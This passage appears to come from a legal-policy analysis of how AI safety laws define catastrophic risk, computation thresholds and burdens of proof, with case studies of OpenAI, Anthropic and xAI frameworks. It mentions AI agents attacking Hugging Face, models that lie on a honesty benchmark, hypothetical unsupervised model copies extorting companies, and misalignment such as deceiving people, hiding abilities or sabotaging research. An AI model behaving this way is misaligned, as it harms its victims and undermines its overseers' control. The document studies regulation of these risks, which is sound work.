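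Figures for the size of the harm are easier to check after an attack, because anyone can count casualties, but before it they are forecasts too. They also create a sharp cutoff. Suppose a model creates a 40% yearly chance of an attack that kills 40 people and injures nobody else. It would cause 16 deaths a year on average, four times as many as the model in the main example. But this would not count as a catastrophic risk in any of the three states unless the attack also did more than $1 billion of property damage.

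### A closed list or a general clause

With a closed list, developers know what to test for, and a court can apply the law without guessing what legislators intended. The list fails when the danger arises in a way legislators left out, as with the cyberattack that people direct. SB 1047 had a list followed by a general clause for other threats of comparable severity. The EU's definition is almost entirely a general clause, so it covers far more, but a developer that has to look for negative effects on "society as a whole" can never be sure it has finished looking.

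A vague clause causes few problems in a law that requires a company to describe its risks, but a company facing a ban can fairly ask exactly what it must avoid.

Drafters also need to know what the definition will be used for, because a broad one can protect developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill separate from the similarly named enacted statute, would free a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published and followed certain safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused in ways the bill lists. As written, it would protect the developer from claims over harms that meet this threshold but not from claims over smaller ones.

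### One incident or accumulated harm

The "single incident" requirement is hard to apply because none of the three states defines "incident". Suppose copies of a model, running without supervision, extort $50 million from each of thirty companies over six months. The losses total $1.5 billion, but the extortion could count as one incident or thirty.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought over similar wording, with billions of dollars at stake. They disputed whether two planes hitting two towers were one "occurrence" or two. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, whose policies had different wording.

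A drafter who dropped the requirement would do better to add up only harms with a common cause, such as the same flaw or the same attacker, than to add up all the harm a model contributes to in a year. Some insurance policies already group harms this way, and doing so here would bring in the thirty extortions and leave out unrelated accidents. If all harm counted, a model with hundreds of millions of users might well contribute to more than 50 serious injuries a year through bad advice about medicines or electrical repairs. A law about catastrophes would then become a general product safety law that covers every popular model.

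### Bans defined by their outcome

Some proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) define it as whatever could lead to human extinction. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 essay, argues that if only the outcome identifies what is banned, nobody can apply the ban until the outcome has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to apply it.

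This argument does not quite hold logically, because whether something "could lead to" extinction is a forecast, and refugee law shows that officials can act on forecasts. The practical objection is stronger. A developer could not tell in advance whether its next model was illegal, and a prosecutor would have to prove a contested prediction about an event with no precedent. The company could finish the model while the case was being argued. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk by its outcome, but the amount of computation triggers its main duties, so they can begin in time even if people dispute the forecast.

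The lawyer wants bans to target measurable precursors instead, on the model of nuclear arms control. The essay's examples include 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. For AI, the lawyer suggests, only as illustrations, capabilities such as replicating without human help, acquiring resources at scale and deceiving people systematically. The lawyer predicts that if safety researchers leave this work to policymakers, the policymakers will fall back on computation thresholds because computation is easy to measure, and company lawyers will find ways around those thresholds.

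The nuclear comparison is looser than the essay implies. International inspectors use those quantities of plutonium and uranium to plan their checks, and the missile figures come from an export-control arrangement, so none of them is a treaty ban. They were also easier to choose, because physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. Nobody knows how well a model must replicate before extinction becomes a realistic danger, so any threshold would be a much rougher judgment. An inspector could still test a model's ability to replicate before anyone was hurt.

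## Choosing a measurable trigger and keeping it up to date

Catastrophic risk would be a poor test for deciding which developers SB 53 covers, and California doesn't use it. A company needs to know before a training run whether the law will apply, since it may have to write a safety framework and secure its servers during the run. At that stage, nobody can say whether the finished model will be able to help someone make a weapon.

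A trigger based on danger would also discourage developers from looking for dangerous properties in their models, because finding one would bring them under the law (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). Governments and the public depend on these developers for much of what they know about the newest models.

Legislators therefore choose a trigger that is easier to observe, such as training computation, test results, an estimate of risk, the size of the company or an official's decision. The current laws all combine at least two of these.

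### Counting operations before training starts

A developer can calculate in advance how much computation a training run will use, because it knows which chips it has reserved and for how long. If a company books 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they will perform about 7 × 10²³ operations a day. The run will pass the EU's limit of 10²⁵ operations after about two weeks and the American limit of 10²⁶ after about 145 days, so the length of the booking largely determines which laws apply.

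An outsider who can't see the booking can make a rough estimate from the size of the model and the amount of text used to train it. Developers measure size in parameters, which are mostly the model's weights, and text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The usual rule of thumb is therefore

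total operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | EU limit (10²⁵) | California, New York and Illinois limit (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

The formula counts only the parameters the model uses for each token, which can be far fewer than the total. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion at a time needs only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations for the same 20 trillion tokens, which is below both limits. An outsider who knows only the advertised size could easily overestimate the number of operations.

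The amount of computation used to train a model helps predict its ability because of what researchers call scaling laws. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a model's prediction errors fall at a fairly steady rate as developers add computation and data, and that models with fewer errors usually do better on practical tasks. But no research has identified 10²⁶ operations as the point where models become dangerous. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, supporters of California's SB 1047 mostly defended that threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

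Passing the EU's limit creates only a presumption, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of 27 July 2026). In the three American states, a developer that passes the limit is covered by the law, and one that also has annual revenue above $500 million has heavier duties. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes these rules for California, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes them for Illinois. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's revenue test replaced an earlier one based on spending on computation.

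### Two weeks to report a prediction

In the EU, a developer must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of a model passing the limit or of learning that it will. The preamble to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, justifies early notification on the grounds that training takes a lot of planning and developers allocate computing resources at the start, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the limit.

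This is a forecast about a forecast. The developer predicts that its run will pass 10²⁵ operations, and the legislators who chose that figure had predicted that models of that size would be capable enough to pose systemic risk. The developer's prediction is much the easier of the two. If it reserves enough chips on 1 March for a run of 3 × 10²⁵, it should notify by 15 March, even if training won't finish until summer. (It can argue in the same notice that its model is an exception.)

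The difficult case is a developer that plans a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, likes the results and keeps extending it. It may be hard to identify the day the company learned that the model would cross the threshold. A regulator would probably look at the company's budget and chip bookings, which are better evidence than anyone's memory.

An early notice does little harm if the developer then cancels the run, but a late one can be a serious problem when the developer intends to publish the model's weights, because, according to the preamble, compliance may be harder to secure after an open-source release.

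New York's law also counts computation that a company intends to use. Under the New York State Senate's text, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to meet the limit. A company that intends to meet the limit is therefore covered on the first day of training, even if it has performed only 10²³ operations.

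### How a small model can get past the limit

When legislators first proposed computation limits, roughly 99% of a model's training computation went into pretraining, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The rest went into fine-tuning on selected examples and into reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that by July 2025, industry observers thought these later stages accounted for 10% to 20% of the total, and many expected the share to grow.

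The amount of later training can change a model's legal status. If pretraining takes 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations and later training makes up a tenth of the total, the total is about 9.4 × 10²⁵, which is below the American limit. If later training makes up a fifth, the total is about 1.06 × 10²⁶, which is above it. New York's definition includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and California's includes fine-tuning, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

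Counting the later stages corrects the total but treats every operation alike. If an operation spent on reinforcement learning adds more to a model's abilities than one spent on pretraining, two models with the same total may differ greatly in ability.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list other counting problems that a statute would have to settle. Training runs often fail partway and restart from an earlier copy, so somebody has to decide whether the wasted operations count. Developers also use one model to write training text for another, which New York's definition doesn't mention. Having a 405-billion-parameter model write 5 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, two-fifths of the EU's limit. Two states with the same limit could settle these problems differently and so disagree about whether a model is covered.

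Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, is a bigger gap. Training a 30-billion-parameter student model on 5 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the American limit. New York's original law would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the amended definitions have no such rule.

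A company that distils its own large model is already a frontier developer, though it needn't publish a safety report for the smaller model. Another company that distils the same model may fall outside the law entirely.

A developer can also improve a model's results after training by running more computation each time somebody uses it. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through many intermediate steps before it answers, and it does better on many tasks when it has time for more of them. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan say o1-mini almost certainly fell below the limit in SB 1047. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train.

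Caputo thought in early 2025 that this might undermine the whole approach. Leading developers had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. He acknowledged that others disagreed. Developers have continued to train very large models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations and that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027.

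The limit still covers the largest models, but its main weakness is that it can miss small models that inherit or approach the abilities of larger ones. It is therefore a reasonable way to decide who should test models and report the results, but a poor guide to which models are safe to release.

### Testing for ability

A capability test measures the danger more directly. But testers need a model to test, so a developer learns too late whether it should have complied from the start of training. Testing unfinished versions helps only partly, because a model's abilities may still be changing.

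The Biden administration ran into this problem in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how the order first defined the models of concern by ability, such as substantially lowering the barrier for a non-expert to make a biological weapon. Companies couldn't easily have applied that definition to a planned training run, so the order based its reporting duties on computation until the Department of Commerce could write technical conditions. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models, but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the idea of a lower biological threshold is still useful because it lets a legislature monitor small specialised models without lowering the limit for other models.

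In the EU, a model's capabilities are formally the main test, and computation only creates a presumption that the model meets it. Caputo expected computation to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with few staff needs a simple way to choose which models to examine.

Tests are more useful as a second trigger, after a computation threshold has brought a developer under the law. The law can then require stronger safeguards if a test result is worrying. The developer has less reason to avoid testing because it is covered either way, but a bad result would still bring extra work, so the law would also have to require the test.

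### Limits on the risk itself

A regulator could instead set a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability and severity of harm it will tolerate. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) think that risk thresholds are in principle the ideal basis for safety decisions, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to depend on these thresholds.

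They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's capabilities to the harm, and works backwards to find the capability level at which the risk exceeds that limit.

Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most a 0.1% yearly chance that an AI model enables a deadly biological attack. Its analysts believe that ten groups a year would attempt one, that all of them lack workable instructions, and that a group with instructions would still have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing the other steps. If the model gave every group workable instructions, the added risk would be about 1% a year. To stay within the limit, the model can give them to no more than one group in ten. Testers can measure this by asking volunteers with similar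 skills to produce instructions with the model's help, and the capability threshold would be a 10% success rate.

The threshold in this example depends heavily on the assumed number of terrorist groups, which a trial with volunteers can't measure. If there are really a hundred such groups, the threshold falls to 1%, which would take a much larger trial to detect.

For this reason, Koessler and colleagues say a risk threshold should inform decisions without settling them. A developer that crosses one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests with outsiders involved. A company might also keep a capability threshold that its estimates suggest is too lax, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability brings large benefits. The second exception seems generous to the company, which would be weighing its own product's benefits against a risk to other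 people.

Unlike case-by-case judgment, a fixed limit stops a company from first learning the risk of its new model and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step of an attack to a different assessor, so that one person estimates the chance of acquiring the materials and another the chance of releasing the weapon. This makes the result harder to steer, but the estimates are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. If five assessors' estimates are each too low by a factor of two, the final figure is too low by a factor of 32.

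### What aviation and nuclear power can teach

Other industries already use numerical limits. American aviation regulators say a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For a fleet that flies 20 million hours a year, that means one such failure every fifty years on average. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it creates a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public, and the risk is broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those figures, many industries require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an operator must keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

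Regulators set very different risk limits, even for physical hazards they understand fairly well. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British body treated a yearly chance of one in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss body set the limit for fixed installations and tunnels at one in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. A model that added 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack killing 200 people, as in the earlier example, would far exceed both limits, even allowing for the smaller number of deaths.

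American rocket launch rules show why a limit must also specify which dangers it covers. Regulators used to limit the risks from a launch's debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The number more than tripled, but the total permitted risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million.

Someone drafting an AI limit would face the same choice and some harder ones. A limit that counted only harm within a year might leave out a weapon that takes three years to build. Koessler and colleagues would usually count the risk a model adds to what existed before, but then the drafter has to decide whether that baseline includes rival models. If it does, every developer can say its own model adds almost nothing, because a competitor's model already offers the same help.

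Aviation and nuclear engineers can draw on long operating records and test many parts separately. AI developers have far less data on severe accidents, and they also have to deal with attackers, who adapt in ways that metal fatigue doesn't.

### What experts thought in 2024

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about all these options in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people, most of them from an OECD expert network. Of these, 166 took part in September and October 2024, and 116 finished. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

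| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Computation alone should not determine whether risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Computation should identify systems that need more scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training computation | 0.28 |
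| There should be a single computation threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Experts disagreed most about whether to use computation at all, and their views differed partly by employer. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 on using computation to pick out systems for more scrutiny, while everyone else averaged 0.79. Companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, although their staff may also know more about the measure's flaws. The average was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release.

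These results roughly match Koessler and colleagues' proposal, but they aren't an independent test of it, since Schuett worked on both. The survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, and its authors warn that it may have implied they were. Respondents answered at about the time OpenAI released o1, so many probably hadn't had long to consider how the computation used when running a model would affect the limits.

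### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover the companies that build the most advanced models and would mostly stop trying to identify which models are dangerous. Their sample trigger applies to a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company knows its budget, so it can also tell whether it is covered before training ends.

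They argue that AI resembles banking because much of the danger depends on what a developer does, such as how well it guards its research secrets or checks its staff for saboteurs. Counting training operations would not reveal weaknesses in these practices. A bank's products can similarly become risky overnight if the bank starts making bad decisions, so regulators watch the bank. American law instead regulates drugs one product at a time, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

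A company trigger also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. New York requires a safety report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, and has large developers describe their own criteria for when a modification is substantial. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities found in any of its models, and report big decisions in between. This would cover a distilled model with 30 billion parameters along with everything else the company makes.

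The obvious way to evade such a rule is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier. New York's revenue test already counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

They take a different objection more seriously. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a company could build one for $20 million and stay well below the trigger. They admit they have no very good answer. Their proposal would still cover the firms most likely to discover such an ability first, but a statute that relied on it alone would miss the firms that copied them.

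Revenue, which the three states use, is a weaker guide than spending. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product to sell could train the largest model in the world and still escape California's heavier duties, though not the lighter ones. A profitable company with one modest frontier model would face both sets of duties. Revenue is easy to audit, however, and it does show who can afford the paperwork.

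The state laws are also less focused on companies than they appear. A company's revenue helps determine whether it must publish a safety framework, but in New York the framework has to cover only that company's frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill introduced in July 2026, would set different duties for developers of different sizes, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

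### Letting an official decide

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the computation limit as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that meet the main test. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. The Act gives it seven criteria to consider, including the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many people use it.

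The Commission's power to designate models could cover a distilled model with unusual abilities, and the criterion on number of users could matter for a moderately capable model that is very widely used. But designation usually has to wait until officials know enough about the model, which may be after its release. It also requires skilled staff, and small developers would find it harder to predict a designation than to count operations. Designation therefore works better as a supplement to a fixed trigger than as a replacement, because the computation limit would still apply if the Commission never used its power.

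### Changing the number

A limit of 10²⁶ operations will become outdated, and it could end up covering too many models or too few. As chips become cheaper, more companies will pass the limit, including some well behind the frontier. Better training methods will let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a growing number of capable models will fall below it. If these methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today would need only 1.25 × 10²⁵.

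The drafters of SB 1047 tried to address both problems at different times. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that the May 2024 version also covered any model trained with enough computation to be expected to perform as well as a 10²⁶-operation model from 2024, which would have kept more efficient models within the law. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this provision with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which would have exempted cheaper models. The final version also allowed a state agency to change the computation figure, but not the cost figure, starting in January 2027.

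The laws now in force differ in who can make such a change:

- In the EU, the Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with technology, for instance when training methods become more efficient. It does this by delegated act, a rule it can make without new legislation, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block it. The limit was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.
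- In California, the Department of Technology's annual review ends in recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law.
- In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services must publish a yearly report from January 2028 and can recommend changes in it. Again, the legislature would have to act on them.

The EU's method is faster, but the American method protects the threshold from an administration that wants to weaken it, which is a concern after the EPA withdrew its finding on greenhouse gases. A drafter could combine the two by letting an agency move the threshold within a range fixed in the statute, such as between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷.

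A review should check whether the limit catches too few models or too many. The clearest sign that it catches too few would be a model below it that matches covered models on tests of dangerous abilities. Other signs would be serious incidents involving models below the limit and a cluster of training runs that stop just short of it. If the limit catches too many, regulators should see a growing number of reports on models that nobody considers advanced, and assessments that keep finding nothing. Crowell & Moring cites a projection of more than 200 models above 10²⁶ by 2030. Even with that many models, the burden may be manageable if a dozen companies make nearly all of them.

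A reviewer who finds so many models covered might want to raise the threshold so that the law again applies only to the most advanced. That would make sense if the law is meant to give the government early warning of new abilities, but it would be a mistake if the law is meant to prevent attacks. A model that can help someone make a nerve agent doesn't become safer when a better model comes out, and by then more people may be able to afford to train one like it.

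## Showing that a model has reached the threshold

It is harder to establish whether a finished model could break into a bank's network than whether its training run passed 10²⁶ operations, which the developer's records can settle. Testers can try only some of the methods an attacker might use, and their results often conflict. The law therefore needs a burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

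### One test result, two answers

Suppose a law requires stronger safeguards for any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. A new model succeeds in 12 of 15 simulated attacks, but it fails some of the hardest ones, and nobody was defending the test network. Careful assessors estimate a 30% chance that the model has this ability.

If a regulator must show that the model probably has the ability, a 30% chance that it does is too low, and the developer can release the model without the safeguards. If the developer must show that the model lacks the ability, for example by bringing that chance below 5%, then 30% is too high and the safeguards apply.

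| Assessors' estimate that the model has the ability | Regulator must show that it does (above 50%) | Developer must show that it doesn't (below 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 30% | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 70% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

If a hundred models produced this result and the assessors were right, 30 of them would be dangerous. Putting the burden of proof on the regulator would leave those 30 without safeguards, while putting it on the developer would impose safeguards on 70 harmless models. Under the formula from refugee law, a cut-off of 5% implies that missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as imposing safeguards on a harmless one. That seems reasonable for a model that might help to spread a disease, but excessive for one that might help with petty fraud.

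The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a model's risks. A developer that has to show its model is safe has a reason to run better tests, because only a convincing result will free it from the duty. If the regulator has to show that the model is dangerous, the developer benefits from leaving the question open.

The main objection is that an absence is hard to prove. If no available test can establish "below 5%", every model will fail, and the legislature will have imposed the safeguards on everyone without admitting it. Lord Nicholls had a similar worry that parents in child protection cases would have to disprove an accusation.

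### Rebutting the EU's presumption

In the EU, once a model passes the computation limit, the burden of proof is on its developer. In any arguments it sends with its notice under Article 52, the developer must show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

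The Commission published guidelines on these rules in July 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the developer has to argue from what the model can do, and showing that safeguards control the risk isn't enough. This makes sense because safeguards can fail, and a developer could otherwise cite its existing safeguards to escape the duty to maintain them. The developer can still use its safeguards later to show that it is meeting its duties.

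Evidence that a model scores well below the leading models on a broad set of tests would help a developer. But DLA Piper warns that it may be difficult to show that dangerous properties have not emerged and will not emerge. This is even harder when the notice is due before training ends, because the developer then has to predict the abilities of an unfinished model, perhaps by extrapolating from smaller ones. A government rebutting the asylum presumption from past persecution usually has an easier task, since it can point to changed conditions.

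The Commission also has wide discretion, since it decides whether a model matches "the most advanced models", and that standard moves whenever a better model appears. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could take a different view.

If the Commission itself has designated a model that is below the limit, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new, objective and detailed reasons.

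### When a company cannot rule out the danger

The three American statutes don't specify who must prove that a model is dangerous, and they let each large company decide in its safety framework when stronger safeguards apply. The companies have therefore had to choose a burden of proof, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have at times chosen the precautionary one.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included filters that blocked dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Its framework required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had been able to do for every earlier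 model.

OpenAI made a similar decision about cybersecurity in February 2026. Its Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a large scale. It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

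OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a public report on the coding model's tests and safeguards, describes three tests that the company used. It had studied past incidents of severe harm and picked one test for each of three skills that all the attackers had needed:

- In simulated networks, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 attack scenarios, against 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as a success if the model managed it at least once in 16 attempts.
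- In a test of finding and exploiting known kinds of flaws in web applications, it succeeded 90% of the time, against 87% for its predecessor.
- In professional-level hacking puzzles, it did no better than its predecessor.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. But OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for High, because the simulated networks lacked active defences and the puzzles tested skills in isolation. The model also solved none of the long, multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, an outside security laboratory. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but would treat it as High because it could not rule that out.

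This seems a fair reading of mixed evidence, and it shows how quickly a negative finding can become outdated. Three months earlier, OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach High, but predicted that its models soon would.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, Fortune (2026) reported. The difference between his post and the system card didn't affect the safeguards, which OpenAI applied regardless. But it could matter a great deal under a statute whose duties began when a company "determined" that its model was dangerous, because a court would have to decide which of the two counted as the determination.

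On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model, as *Path to Astra* explains. Two days later it began a limited release, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. OpenAI's precautionary approach therefore led to stricter controls more than three weeks before the company reached a firm conclusion.

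None of these companies has published how small a probability must be before it counts as ruled out. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating likelihood in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and writing down the assumptions behind each estimate. A statute could then treat a danger as ruled out only if no part of the band exceeds a stated limit. With a limit of 1%, a band of 0.1% to 1% would pass and a band of 0.5% to 5% would not. A company could still choose a band that suits it, but it would have to show its reasoning.

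Precaution is also easier when a company can add safeguards and still sell the model, as it could in all three cases. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's framework, has said that its earlier commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare dangerous capabilities absent, because crossing a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. He is quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which also sets out the Midas Project's side of a dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex.

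### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project is a group that monitors whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Days after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, it claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the dispute could become the first test of those provisions.

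The disagreement is about what High triggers. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), the framework's protections for a model that is High in cybersecurity include tighter security, safeguards against misuse by customers, and safeguards against misalignment when the company uses the model heavily in its own work. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging research.

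The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had treated the model as High and so needed the misalignment safeguards, which it apparently didn't have in place. OpenAI had already said in the system card that it had recently realised the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Since it didn't think the model had that ability, it believed it had complied.

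The two readings can be set side by side:

| High in cybersecurity? | Long-range autonomy? | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| Yes | No | Safeguards required | Not required |
| No | Either | Not required | Not required |

As Nolan describes the framework, the Midas Project's reading is more natural, because the text ties the safeguards to heavy internal use without mentioning autonomy there. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed.

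OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its work after an hour would struggle to copy itself off the company's servers. But when a company explains what its rule meant in the same document that announces the release, a court has little reason to believe the company meant that all along.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to show whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability on those tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

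OpenAI thus applied different burdens of proof to the two parts of its condition. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy because nobody had shown otherwise. If it had applied the "cannot rule out" standard to both, it would probably have had to adopt the safeguards. OpenAI conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only afterwards, would not be adequate as a full set of safeguards against these risks.

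No regulator or court appears to have ruled publicly on the allegation. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Attorney General later opened an inquiry into a different event, the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The office served a subpoena in that inquiry on 1 October (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

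The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among many other things, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. But the statutes named on the complaint's cover page are California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53 and don't depend on any AI company's framework. OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

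### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

Under SB 53, the state can enforce a company's threshold only as far as the company wrote it clearly. The February dispute was about whether the framework contained a particular condition. By July, the dispute was about the Critical threshold. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the models behind the Hugging Face attack had met it. But Johnston acknowledged to Nolan that the framework refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that it was unclear whether the flaws in that attack were serious enough to count. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about it.

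A numerical threshold can help, but a company can still dispute which models it covers. Gallagher reports that xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. The framework wasn't clear enough about which models the limit covered to prevent this argument. A later xAI model scored 49%, just inside the limit.

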